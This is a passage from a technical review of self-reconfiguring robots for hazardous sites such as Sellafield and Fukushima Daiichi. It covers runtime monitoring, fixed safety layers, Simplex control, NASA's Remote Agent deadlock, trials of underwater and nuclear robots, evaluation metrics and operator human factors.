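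The project also studies how to test the loop. In *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025) search for small changes to a ship's route that make its navigation unstable, to test whether the planner responds with a suitable adaptation and the Legitimate step evaluates it correctly. In trials on three simulated vessels, the version of the search that worked best varied by vessel. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a similar use of simulated scenarios for a robot that had yet to receive MAPLE-K.

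A check based on tests also needs tests that can find faults. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, measured this by switching off random parts of neural networks and recording whether a set of test images revealed the damage. For a robot that finds screws in laptops, they made 54 damaged versions. The 25 images taken in normal light revealed no missed screws in any version, while the 125 images with varied exposure revealed missed screws in all 54. The second set was five times larger, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but an engineer who tested only in normal light would have been far too confident in the network.

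CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official account of the RoboSAPIENS project up to June 2025, describes design tools but no test results. The project aims for validation in a laboratory, and scheduled trials on four laboratory-scale robot applications by December 2026. The evidence for the Legitimate step so far comes mostly from simulations and one small research robot, in conditions very different from those in a waste cell.

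### Watching the assumptions while the robot works

The approval of the backup cameras depends on an image arriving every 0.2 seconds and on brakes that work as recorded. The proof has the form

assumptions ⇒ the arm can stop within 10 centimetres,

so it guarantees nothing once an assumption fails. A runtime monitor can check the assumptions while the robot works and trigger a fail-safe action when conditions leave the range the proof covers. Engineers should generate the monitor from the same specification as the proof. Otherwise the proof might assume an image every 0.2 seconds while the monitor tolerates a gap of 0.5.

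If the backup cameras slow to one image every 0.4 seconds, the stopping distance at 0.2 metres per second grows to 12 centimetres. But the monitor can apply the brakes once 0.2 seconds have passed without an image. By then the arm has moved 4 centimetres, and it needs another 2 to stop. If the monitor ran only once a second, the arm could travel more than 20 centimetres, so the calculation has to include the monitor's delay.

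*Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024) applies such checks to every command. The robot calculates a movement and carries it out only after monitors in its digital twin approve it. If they reject it, the robot takes new sensor readings and calculates another. This catches errors before they reach the motors, but the robot has to wait for a reply before each movement, and a robot in a shielded cell may have a poor connection to a computer outside.

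The monitor must also change with the configuration. A monitor set for 30 images a second would raise an alarm as soon as the arm switched to its slower backups. The same work recommends storing the monitored properties outside the monitors so that engineers can change them, but warns that such monitors are difficult to build. But if the managing system can rewrite the limits, a fault in that system could loosen them. It would be safer to let the system choose only from sets of limits that engineers have already approved.

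Runtime verification gives precise information about what the robot has done but covers few of the robot's possible behaviors, as *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) points out. A year without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the robot will behave correctly in a configuration it has never used.

Monitors can also miss assumptions that nobody wrote down. *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026) describes a sewing robot whose method had passed tests in a digital twin and a laboratory. In the factory, changes in humidity made the fabric curl, which disrupted grasping and sewing. For the second installation, the engineers added cameras to guide and correct the sewing as it happened. A detector of unfamiliar conditions, such as the ODiSAR system of Isaku and colleagues, might have warned of the problem even if nobody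 had listed humidity as a risk.

### A safety layer that never changes

All these checks become less reliable when the self-model or the managing system is wrong. Engineers can limit the damage with a small safety layer outside the reconfigurable software. An interlock might cut power to the arm when someone opens a cell door, and a separate controller might limit the arm's speed and force regardless of the commands it receives. Brakes that need electricity to stay open will close when the power fails. They should also close if the main computer stops sending a regular signal, because radiation can stop every program on a board at once, as it did in the tests by West and colleagues.

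A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the worst configuration. At 0.1 metres per second, the sorting arm could stop within 10 centimetres even after a delay of 0.9 seconds, but it would work slowly all the time. If engineers set the limit at 0.25 metres per second, which is safe with the main camera, the fixed layer no longer guarantees that the arm will stop within that distance when it uses the backups. The robot then depends on the Legitimate step to apply the lower limit.

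The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, allows more freedom. It pairs a complex controller, which may change or contain errors, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A small decision program lets the complex controller run only while the backup could still bring the machine to safety.

For an arm moving towards a wall, the decision program could allow the complex controller to continue for another period T if

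v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2a) < distance to the wall.

The first two terms give the distance the arm would cover if the complex controller accelerated as hard as possible for the whole period. The last term is the distance the backup would then need to stop. If the arm can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second every second, and the program decides ten times a second, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second must hand over to the backup 23.5 centimetres from the wall. At 0.2 metres per second, it must hand over 7 centimetres from the wall.

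This holds for any of the 59,049 configurations, because the calculation assumes the worst the complex controller could do. But it prevents only collisions with that wall, so the arm could still put highly radioactive waste in the wrong bin. The backup depends on working brakes, and the calculation depends on correct readings of position and speed, so damaged joint sensors could defeat both controllers.

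RoboSAPIENS adds a related safeguard, a trustworthiness checker, at the robot's controller. According to CORDIS, the checker tests whether the assumptions behind an approved plan still hold as the robot runs. The project intends to generate formally verified checkers from specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. RoboSAPIENS's *Methods to produce MAPE-K trustworthiness checkers ensuring safe self-adaptation* schedules their integration with the MAPE-K loop for 2026.

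### The Remote Agent test in space

NASA tried many of these ideas on Deep Space 1, a probe tens of millions of kilometres from Earth. Its Remote Agent software had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults and proposed recoveries. The software took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. Engineers had planned simulated faults because a real one might not have occurred during the test.

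| Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch was stuck on | It tried again, then made a new plan with the camera left on |
| An electronics unit failed | It reactivated the unit |
| A sensor gave false information | It recognised the sensor as unreliable and ignored it |
| A thruster was stuck closed | It switched to a control mode that did not need that thruster |

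The camera fault came on the first day. By the next morning, the ion engine was still running although the plan required it to stop. Two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock. The underlying error allowed this sequence:

1. One thread checked whether an event had happened and found that it had not.
2. Before that thread began to wait, the other thread signalled the event.
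3. The first thread then waited for a signal that had already passed.
4. The second thread eventually needed something from the first and waited too.

The code lacked a lock to prevent interruptions between the check and the start of the wait. The gap was so short that the error had never appeared in ground tests. Controllers switched the Remote Agent off and returned the probe to its ordinary flight software. On 21 May, they ran a shorter test with the three remaining faults, and the Remote Agent handled them all correctly.

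Two years before the flight, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive. They translated the code by hand into a simplified model and found five errors in how its threads interacted. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. One of the five had the same pattern as the deadlock in flight, but the flight error was in a neighbouring part of the executive that the team had not modelled. After the flight, a team using model checking found the flight error quickly.

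Translating programs by hand for checking was slow, which is one reason to check only part of a program. This work led NASA to develop Java PathFinder, which reads a program directly and was the basis for AJPF.

The Remote Agent's plan to stop the engine was correct, so neither a proof about its decisions nor a Legitimate step would have prevented the deadlock. A simple timer outside the executive could have noticed that the engine was still running after its planned shutdown. The ordinary flight software mattered at least as much, because it was reliable and controllers could return to it when the more capable software failed.

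### Robots that redo their own verification

A robot that has changed its software may no longer match the one that engineers verified. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the robot itself should check whether it is still within the limits set when it was certified. The robot would detect that it was leaving those limits, or about to, and act to stop the problem from getting worse, but it would not be expected to issue itself a new certificate.

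The robot compares its self-model with a safety model, which engineers derive from the original safety analysis. In the team's example, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second. The self-model contains the rule

working(antenna) ⇔ send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user),

which means that the antenna is working exactly when the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor concludes that the aircraft cannot send its status and has broken the requirement.

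The rule does not fully support that conclusion. If the antenna is not working, the aircraft cannot send, cannot receive, or can do neither. Only a failure to send would break the requirement. Fisher and colleagues let the agent investigate further, and it may find that sending still works. If not, it could look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing. Separate entries for sending and receiving would avoid the false alarm.

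The proposal also includes verifying the system again when a component changes. Checking that the new component provides what its neighbours require is the easier part. This check compares preconditions and postconditions, as an agent does when it replaces an action. Checking the whole agent again is much harder, because twenty yes-or-no inputs give more than a million combinations in a single round, and the robot may have only a small computer and a few seconds.

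Even a complete check would cover the component's specification rather than its code. If a replacement camera driver is specified to deliver 30 images a second but delivers only 10, the robot can prove that the new configuration is safe and still be wrong. Fisher and colleagues call linking specifications to the contents of components an unsolved challenge. More recently, Sartaj and colleagues listed assurance after an adaptation among the field's open problems.

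A modest version seems achievable for the sorting arm. The arm could check its new configuration against fixed limits and stay stopped if the configuration failed. Engineers could run the longer proof on a computer outside the cell while the arm waited with an empty gripper, but this would not work for a robot that has to keep moving.

### When stopping is not safe

Many fail-safe designs stop the robot. That works for an arm with an empty gripper, but an aircraft has to land, and a drifting underwater vehicle may hit something. If the sorting arm is holding a leaking container, stopping leaves it dripping onto the table. Lowering the container into a tray would be safer, provided the arm can still move accurately.

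A mobile robot that stops in a strong radiation field keeps accumulating damage. At 10 grays an hour, an unshielded computer that fails at about 100 grays would last roughly ten hours. If the operators took longer than that to diagnose the fault that stopped the robot, they might no longer be able to drive it out. Withdrawing along a known route could be safer than stopping, even with a faulty sensor.

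The right fallback therefore depends on what the robot is doing when the fault occurs, so a single default safe plan may not be enough. Before the arm lifts a canister, the software could check that the robot can end the task safely from every stage of the movement, even if any one component fails. With ten components, that means checking ten failures at each stage. Because radiation can damage several parts together, a careful designer would also consider the 45 possible pairs.

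Sometimes the robot will have no safe option. If both the arm's brakes and its position sensors fail while it holds a container, for example, any further movement is risky. To avoid this, the robot should refuse to start a lift with a worn brake, or first ask a person to accept the risk.

### How false fault reports could weaken a robot

A robot that reconfigures when it detects a fault gives an attacker a new way to control it. Without taking over the arm, an attacker with network access could make the robot switch to its backups by sending false reports that the main camera was blurred. Another false report, about one of the backups, would leave the robot with a single, less accurate camera. The Legitimate step might approve each change, because each would be correct if the reports were true.

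In a downgrade attack, an attacker tricks two computers into using an older and weaker form of encryption. An attacker might similarly push the robot towards a configuration with poorer sensors or a program with a known security flaw. False reports could also halt all work by triggering the fail-safe repeatedly, or stop the arm at a bad moment.

ROS makes this easier if engineers leave its communications unprotected, because any program on the network can publish on a topic, including one that carries fault reports. ROS 2 has optional features that verify a message's sender and restrict which programs can publish. These block unknown programs, but not an attacker who has taken over the real camera driver.

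The managing system should therefore confirm a reported fault before it stops using a component that may still work. For example, the sorting arm could locate the fixed mark on its table and compare the mark's position with its joint readings. The system should also treat several simultaneous faults as a possible sign of an attack, although radiation alone can disable two cameras at once.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses diagrams called attack-fault trees to analyse accidental faults and deliberate attacks together, and uses the results to trigger adaptation. Such a tree can help engineers find the combinations of faults and attacks that would cause an accident, but it does not show whether a particular fault report is genuine.

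Engineers can also set a minimum configuration that the robot may not go below on its own. The sorting arm might be allowed to replace its main camera with the two backups, but have to put down its load and wait for a person before working with only one. False reports from an attacker could still halt the sorting, but could not make the arm handle waste with a single camera.

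## What has been tried at nuclear and other hazardous sites

Researchers in Britain have built a robot close to the imaginary waste-sorting arm in the earlier examples. *Autonomous Nuclear Waste Management* (Aitken, Shaukat and colleagues, 2018) describes this laboratory robot, which picks up mock waste canisters, simulates cutting them open and changes its tool when a cut fails. The robots now working at Sellafield and at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011, are much less independent, and people control most of them from a distance.

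### A robot that changes its cutting tool

Aitken and colleagues designed their robot around a real project, the Box Encapsulation Plant at Sellafield. The plant will take in skips of old solid waste and repack the contents in containers filled with grout. Some items need treatment first. Sealed canisters, for example, must be cut open because they may hold liquid or empty space, either of which can weaken the finished package. A robot has to do the cutting because nobody can enter the cell where it happens.

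Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory was already testing large KUKA robot arms for this job, on a rig at Workington with no radioactive material. Operators controlled the arms remotely while watching camera images. Aitken and colleagues set up a smaller version in a Sheffield laboratory, with a lighter KUKA arm, and had a rational agent make the decisions instead of an operator. The robot located canisters with a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by timing reflected light.

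The camera produces a cloud of points in three dimensions, and the vision software finds the canisters in four steps:

1. It discards points that are too near or too far away.
2. It finds the table by fitting flat planes to small random samples of points and keeping the plane that agrees with the most points.
3. It removes the table, ignores anything beyond the table's edges, and groups the remaining points into separate objects.
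4. It fits a cylinder to each object, which gives the canister's position, direction and radius.

The agent receives these figures and instructs the arm to place a canister on a V-shaped block, pick up a cutting tool and move it along the canister's side. It then compares the vision system's report with the result expected from a successful cut. If the two differ, the agent treats the cut as a failure and instructs the arm to try again with a different tool. If they match, the arm moves the canister to the export container. The agent stores each "done" message from the arm as a belief and then deletes it, because a leftover belief about one canister could make it treat the next as already processed.

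Video stills published by Dennis and colleagues show the whole sequence, including a tool that "breaks" during a cut and the agent's order to replace it. But the tools were laser pointers, which leave no cut, so the demonstration could not test whether the camera can tell a complete cut from a shallow one in dented, discoloured metal. It did test the next step, in which the agent responds to a reported failure and the arm carries out the new instruction.

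The agent also assumes that a bad result is caused by a bad tool. If the camera were the cause, the robot could try and reject every tool in the rack.

Aitken and colleagues say they limited self-reconfiguration in the demonstrator to tool changes. Their design would also let the agent ignore a faulty camera and use another, but the demonstrator did not do this. Shackleford, Kuo and Harken (2016) report in *Box Encapsulation Robotics Project* that the Workington rig already had programmed sequences for changing tools. The agent added the ability to decide when a change was needed.

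Aitken and colleagues say the system can process canisters fully autonomously when they arrive continuously and at random. They don't report how many canisters it processed, how often it failed or how many human interventions it avoided. The demonstration shows that the vision software, agent and arm can work together, but not how reliably.

The team had not verified the agent's decisions either. Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the nuclear version focused on reconfiguration rather than verification. Their verified aircraft agent, which uses the same architecture, was meant to supply evidence for certification but flew only in simulation. In related work on autonomous satellites, the architecture supported formal verification and ran on real hardware.

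### What became of the robot and the plant

By 2018, the vision system was running on the Workington rig, and the team was still working with Sellafield and the laboratory to bring the rest into practical use. The agent, the vision software and the gripper control still needed work before they could handle objects other than canisters.

The plant itself seems to have taken a more conventional approach. According to *Sellafield*, by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the plant's operators practise handling and categorising waste with robots in a training hall. The hall can also house a back-up robot in case one at the plant fails. The NDA's description does not mention a rational agent.

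The plant is also years late. In 2016, Shackleford and colleagues expected it to enter service in 2018 and run for 50 years. The contractor Jacobs puts its cost at £1.5 billion and says the waste treatment cell was ready for handover in March 2024. In April 2026, inspectors were still gathering evidence for a decision on whether to permit safety tests without radioactive material, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield* (2026). The NDA expects operations to begin in 2027.

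KUKA is already discontinuing the robot model that the plant uses, so Sellafield Ltd is buying extra ones. This supports part of the demonstrator's design, in which the agent requests a capability, such as moving the arm to a position, and a separate program translates the request for a particular machine. The small Sheffield arm and the larger arms at Workington use different programming languages, but engineers can switch between them by replacing the translation program without changing the agent. A plant that runs for 50 years will probably need several such replacements. Engineers, rather than the robot, would make them, but the same modular design makes self-reconfiguration possible.

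### A submarine for flooded mines

Europe has around 30,000 closed mines, many of them flooded. A European project called UNEXMIN developed the UX-1, an underwater robot that explores and maps flooded tunnels too dangerous for divers. The robot has no real-time link to an operator, so if a thruster fails deep in a mine, it has to adapt without help or it will be stuck there.

Hernandez Corbato, Milosevic and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-control and self awareness for the UX-1 autonomous underwater robot*, applied Metacontrol, the method that chooses among designs prepared by engineers, to four of the robot's eight thrusters. Two of the four drive the robot forward at any time. The software estimates how well a pair will perform with a rule of this form:

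performance of the pair = e × (p₁ + p₂)/2

Here p₁ and p₂ are the current performance of each thruster, from 0 to 1, and e is the pair's suitability for the job. The front pair has an e of 1 and the rear pair has an e of 0.9. If both front thrusters drop to 0.6, the front pair scores 0.6 and a healthy rear pair scores 0.9, so the software switches to the rear pair.

The result also affects the choice of controller. The team assumed that a standard controller works well above 70% thrust and that one based on approximate rules does better below 30%. These figures were only illustrative, and they don't establish which controller is better between 30% and 70%. The average can also hide an imbalance between thrusters. Thrusters at 1.0 and 0.4 get the same score as two at 0.7, but if they are on opposite sides of the hull, the uneven pair will also turn the robot.

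Hernandez Corbato and colleagues tested hypothetical scenarios using only the reasoning software. The UX-1 prototype had already dived in the Kaatiala mine in Finland, but Metacontrol had not yet run on the robot or in a realistic simulation of it.

Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy*, took the work further. They list three common thruster faults: a rotor that stops, an object caught in the propeller, and water inside the thruster. The usual remedy is to turn the thruster off and divide its work among the others. In mathematical terms, the combined effect of the thrusters is

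τ = B·u,

where u lists the thrust from each one and each column of the matrix B describes how that thruster pushes and turns the robot. Turning a thruster off sets its column to zero. A rigid body can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so thrusters alone can control all its motion only while B has six independent columns. A robot with eight thrusters could therefore lose two at most, and fewer if some of the remaining thrusters duplicate one another.

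Aguado and colleagues describe their work on the UX-1 robot as a proof of concept. *Guidance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles in Confined Semistructured Environments* reports tests of the same robot's guidance software, which responds to a low battery or a failed thruster. The tests simulated some or all of the robot's interaction with its surroundings.

Finding a fault may be harder than choosing a response. Hernandez Corbato and colleagues assume that other software correctly reports the condition of every thruster. Rezende Silva and colleagues take a similar shortcut in their simulated pipeline inspection, where the thruster monitor generates failures instead of detecting them and the readings of water visibility follow a sine wave. In a real mine, a robot that moves too slowly might have a damaged propeller, but it might also be moving against a current or dragging old cable.

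### How autonomous today's nuclear robots are

News reports often call any machine without a person inside it a robot, which says little about its autonomy. A more useful test is what would happen if a camera failed:

| Type of control | Response to a failed camera |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator notices and tries to work with the remaining views |
| Automatic routine | The robot repeats a programmed sequence, and a person deals with the failure |
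| Onboard fault handling | A fixed rule stops the robot or starts a particular spare |
| Self-reconfiguration | The robot uses its self-model to find a configuration that can still do the task |

Sellafield's robots are mostly in the first two rows. According to Automate UK, one robot unbolts waste container lids under the control of an industrial computer, with safety interlocks. The robots for the Box Encapsulation Plant combine teleoperation with programmed sequences. Shackleford and colleagues also required collision avoidance and zones that limit where the arm may go. These fixed protections belong in the third row at most. The Auto-SAS waste-sorting project may bring more autonomy, but it is still in development.

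At Fukushima Daiichi, people still control even fairly routine work. In June 2026, the plant's owner, TEPCO, began using a remotely controlled crane to remove fuel from the Unit 2 reactor's storage pool (Jiji Press, *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins*, 2026). Radiation beside the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, so a worker there would reach the American annual dose limit in 10 to 17 hours.

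TEPCO has also used robots to survey the damaged buildings. The Daily Tribune's *Robots Sent Into Fukushima Reactor to Prepare for Debris Removal* describes a survey by two remote-controlled robots, PackBot and the four-legged Spot. In August and September 2025, TEPCO surveyed an access room in Unit 3 with cameras, radiation detectors and 3D mapping equipment, according to its *Investigation Results for the inside of the Unit 3 Personal Access Lock* (2025). A drone later filmed a hole in that unit's pressure vessel, as shown in the Associated Press's *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026).

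The hardest job is removing the melted fuel. The three damaged reactors contain about 880 tonnes of debris, and TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams by October 2026, roughly a billionth of the total. It used a telescopic device that can reach 22 metres into the containment vessel. The Independent reported that the device's tip could take up to 12 days to reach its target for the second sample.

TEPCO began inserting a larger robot arm into Unit 2 on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Over about six months, the arm is due to cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and collect images and three-dimensional data. Its developers had been working on this investigation since 2017, according to IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026). The next debris removal, planned for 2027,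 is likely to yield several grams.

None of these accounts describes a robot that chooses its own software configuration. They may leave out some onboard fault handling, since news reports and company slides rarely cover it.

Ida (2026) reports in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to form a consortium on using AI robots and drones in the Fukushima clean-up. The candidates include robotic arms that cut and remove pipes and drones that inspect buildings, according to Kim (2026) in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. AI that controls a robot's movements would make it more autonomous, but the robot would still need a way to diagnose and replace its own failed components.

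### Robots that got stuck or lost contact

Fukushima Daiichi also has the best-known cases of robots that failed to return. In October 2011, a tracked robot called Quince lost contact with its operators in the Unit 2 building after a problem with its communication cable, and they abandoned it on the third floor. Software reconfiguration might have helped, because the robot's motors and computer may still have been working. When the link failed, a managing system could have started a program to drive the robot back along its recorded route. But Quince would have needed a good map and the ability to descend stairs without an operator, and a snagged cable might have held it back anyway.

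Software would have been less useful in April 2015, when a shape-changing robot got stuck inside the Unit 1 containment vessel after about 10 metres. TEPCO cut its cable and left it there. A robot with a model of its own shape can try other ways of moving, as Bongard and colleagues' four-legged robot did after losing part of a leg. But that robot was on an open floor, and random movements in a gap could wedge a robot more tightly. It would be better to use the model to check whether the robot fits before it enters.

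The first of two robots to enter Unit 2 in February 2017 was clearing a path with a water jet when, after about two hours, radiation began to darken its camera image. Its operators pulled it out while they still could. A self-aware robot could make the same decision by tracking its radiation dose and image quality, without relying on an operator to notice in time.

A week later, a robot nicknamed Scorpion stopped when one of its tracks jammed, and TEPCO had to abandon it. A monitor might have detected the motor working harder than usual and backed the robot away before the track jammed completely, although no software change could have removed debris from the track.

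In September 2024, the cameras at the tip of the telescopic device at Unit 2 stopped sending images, and TEPCO replaced them before collecting the first sample that November. Software could have switched to other cameras on the device that still worked, but those probably could not provide the close view operators needed to pick up a piece of debris weighing less than a gram. Ideally, a self-aware robot would also have determined that the cameras needed replacing and requested the repair.

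Some failures destroy the robot, so self-reconfiguration cannot help. The deep-sea robot Nereus disappeared in 2014 at a depth of about 9,900 metres, probably because part of it imploded. These famous cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that self-reconfiguration would save fewer robots than its supporters might hope. It would probably be more useful against the smaller faults that interrupt ordinary work and rarely make the news.

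### What a convincing trial would measure

Bozhinoski and colleagues urge researchers on self-adaptive robots to move from anecdotal evidence towards data. For a waste-sorting robot, four measures would matter most:

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | Every time a person takes over, restarts or repairs the robot, and how long it takes | A slower robot may need fewer simply because it does less |
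| Recoveries | Faults after which the robot resumes work and meets the task's requirements | The faults may be unusually easy |
| Wrong recoveries | Changes that replace a working component or leave the robot worse off | A short trial may contain none by luck |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the start of the fault until the robot and its load are safe | A good average may hide a few dangerous delays |

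The first measure can easily improve without the robot becoming more reliable. Suppose one piece of waste in 900 needs human help. An arm that takes 20 seconds per piece sorts 180 pieces an hour and needs 0.2 interventions an hour. If it switches to the more careful configuration that takes 32 seconds, it needs only 0.125 interventions an hour, even if it still fails on one piece in 900. A trial should therefore also report interventions per thousand pieces.

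Rezende Silva and colleagues introduced a related measure for their underwater vehicle, the time a managing system takes to react to a problem and adapt. But a robot can adapt quickly and still be in danger, for example if it switches cameras in two seconds while a canister slips from its gripper. For a robot that handles waste, the measured time should end only when the load is secure.

Researchers would have to introduce most of the faults deliberately, because natural ones are rare. This would make the monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in normal work. Only 9% of alarms were real in the earlier example, where faults were rare, but 97% of the same monitor's alarms would be real if a quarter of the operations in a trial contained a fault. The trial therefore also needs long periods of normal work, in which any reconfiguration counts as wrong unless the robot has a real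 fault.

People outside the design team should choose the faults and keep them secret. Some faults should be gradual, such as the slow failure of a camera that has already absorbed a large radiation dose, and some should affect two parts at once. A few should be impossible to fix in software, to test whether the robot stops and asks for help.

A test should compare a self-reconfiguring robot with one controlled by an operator and one that follows a short list of fixed rules, all sorting the same waste. If the fixed rules work equally well, the self-model may not be worth its extra complexity. Sellafield's training hall would suit this test because it has robots for the real task and no radioactive material.

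Tests also need a large number of faults. A robot that makes no wrong recoveries in 30 independent trials could still have a true rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a wrong recovery, or 30 working days at ten faults a day.

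## What remains for the human supervisor

A robot that needs fewer interventions does not necessarily leave its operator with less work. If it handles the easy problems itself and passes on the hard ones, the operator can intervene far less often and still be almost as busy.

If one operator looks after six robots, and each needs help twice an hour for five minutes, the 12 calls fill the operator's whole hour. If new software lets the robots resolve 70% of these calls themselves, 3.6 an hour remain. These are the difficult ones, and if they take 15 minutes each, the operator is still busy for 54 minutes of every hour.

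These figures are illustrative, but the same relation holds for any others:

new workload ÷ old workload = share of cases left × (new time per case ÷ old time per case)

In this example, the product is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the remaining cases still took five minutes, the operator would be busy only 30% of the time.

The sum leaves out the 8.4 changes an hour that the robots now make themselves. If the operator spends 45 seconds reading about each one, that adds 6.3 minutes and fills the hour again, even before any false alarms. Calls can also overlap. During a 15-minute case, the other five robots make 0.75 calls on average, so if calls come at random, there is about a 53% chance that at least one more robot stops and has to wait. The robots do get more sorting done because most faults no longer keep them waiting for a person, but one operator still could not supervise 20 of them.

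### Who decides on a change

How much work a reconfiguration makes for the operator depends partly on who has to approve it. British defence researchers devised a scale for this called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), originally for software that assists fighter pilots. It has six levels, which would work like this when the sorting arm's overhead camera fails:

| PACT level | The software's authority | Response to the failed camera |
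|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | None | The operator finds the fault and changes cameras |
| 1, at call | Gives advice on request | The robot lists usable configurations if the operator asks |
| 2, advisory | Offers advice unprompted | The robot proposes the backup cameras, and the operator makes the switch |
| 3, in support | Acts once a person agrees | The robot proposes the switch and makes it after approval |
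| 4, in direct support | Acts unless a person objects | The robot announces the switch and makes it unless the operator vetoes it |
| 5, automatic | Acts alone | The robot makes the switch and reports it afterwards |

A robot can have different levels for different actions. The sorting arm could lengthen its camera's exposure at level 5, switch to both backups at level 4, and ask for approval at level 3 before relaxing an accuracy limit.

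The robot's level of autonomy can also change during the work, and either the person or the software can change it. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) compared two arrangements with 20 people who drove a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue course. All of them could switch between a joystick and autonomous navigation, and for ten of them the software could also switch when the robot was doing worse than expected. During each run, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds and, at another point, gave the person a 30-second puzzle about rotated shapes.

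The two groups navigated equally well, so letting the software take the initiative brought no measurable benefit on this course, which the researchers describe as being of medium difficulty. Both groups preferred using more autonomy to driving by joystick.

### Taking over after a long watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then handle the hardest cases with skills that have faded through lack of use. If the six robots settled 99% of their cases, the operator would get about one call in an eight-hour shift, and it would probably be difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

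People are also poor at watching for rare events. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched for two hours as a pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

After noticing a problem, the supervisor still has to decide what to do about it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. People with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves, and how much of that grasp they had lost depended on how much control they had kept before the failure. They probably lost it because they had gone from working through the information to passively receiving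 it. A supervisor who only reads reports from level 5 receives information in much the same passive way.

Supervisors also need time to regain physical control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated car. That delay is acceptable for an arm that has stopped with an empty gripper, but an underwater vehicle drifting at half a metre per second would travel up to 20 metres in that time.

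Waste cells are very different from clocks and cars, but experiments on nuclear tasks suggest that takeovers would be at least as hard there. In *Human factors issues in telerobotic decommissioning of legacy nuclear facilities* (2019), Talha found conventional remote manipulation extremely slow and difficult. Ability varied significantly between people, although simple tests of spatial awareness may predict it. In an earlier experiment, described in *Towards robotic decommissioning of legacy nuclear plant* (Talha and colleagues, 2016), participants picked up and placed objects by remote control in five trials. According to Chiou and colleagues, participants became significantly faster over the trials because they had not had enough training beforehand, and the gap between the best and worst performers narrowed.

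More training helps, but it is hard to know how much is enough. Chiou and colleagues trained people for 20 to 25 minutes and let them start the trials only after they had completed an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision. Participants were still improving after five trials and about an hour and a quarter. An operator who takes over a robot once a week for 15 minutes gets about 13 hours of practice a year, in short, widely spaced sessions.

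Noise in the control room can also affect the supervisor's performance. In the study by Marturi and colleagues, ten novices used a robot arm to press three buttons in order. Their success rate was 0.95 in two quiet trials and 0.87 in two later trials with recorded factory noise. Practice should have made the later trials easier, so the true effect of the noise may be larger. Participants found intermittent sounds especially distracting, so having six robots beep at every change could distract the supervisor.

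*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* describes a field exercise in which the first mission served as a warm-up. The operators drove a robot out of a warehouse, stacked six small wooden pieces into a slide and released a steel ball at the top. The paper reports that this improved the coordination of mind, eyes and hands before the real missions. A supervisor who has to take over from a robot in trouble gets no warm-up, unless the site provides a simulator or has operators drive the robots regularly when nothing is wrong.

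Asking operators whether they feel ready is an unreliable check. *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly* (2020) reports that an assembly task took 27% longer when people did it remotely, and that their ratings of their own workload and situational awareness did not match their performance. A better check would be to have the supervisor locate an object or move the empty gripper to a marked point before taking full control.

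### A robot that is not as the operator remembers it

A self-reconfiguring robot is harder to take over than an ordinary one because it may change its own setup between manual sessions. The operator may have last driven the sorting arm with a fixed overhead view and a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. The arm may now use a wrist camera whose view turns with the gripper, so that pushing the joystick left moves the gripper towards the top of the screen. The speed limit may also be lower, and the operator could mistake the slower response for another fault.

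An even worse mistake would be to undo the repair. If the operator sees that the usual camera is off and turns it back on, the location program may start receiving the bad images again.

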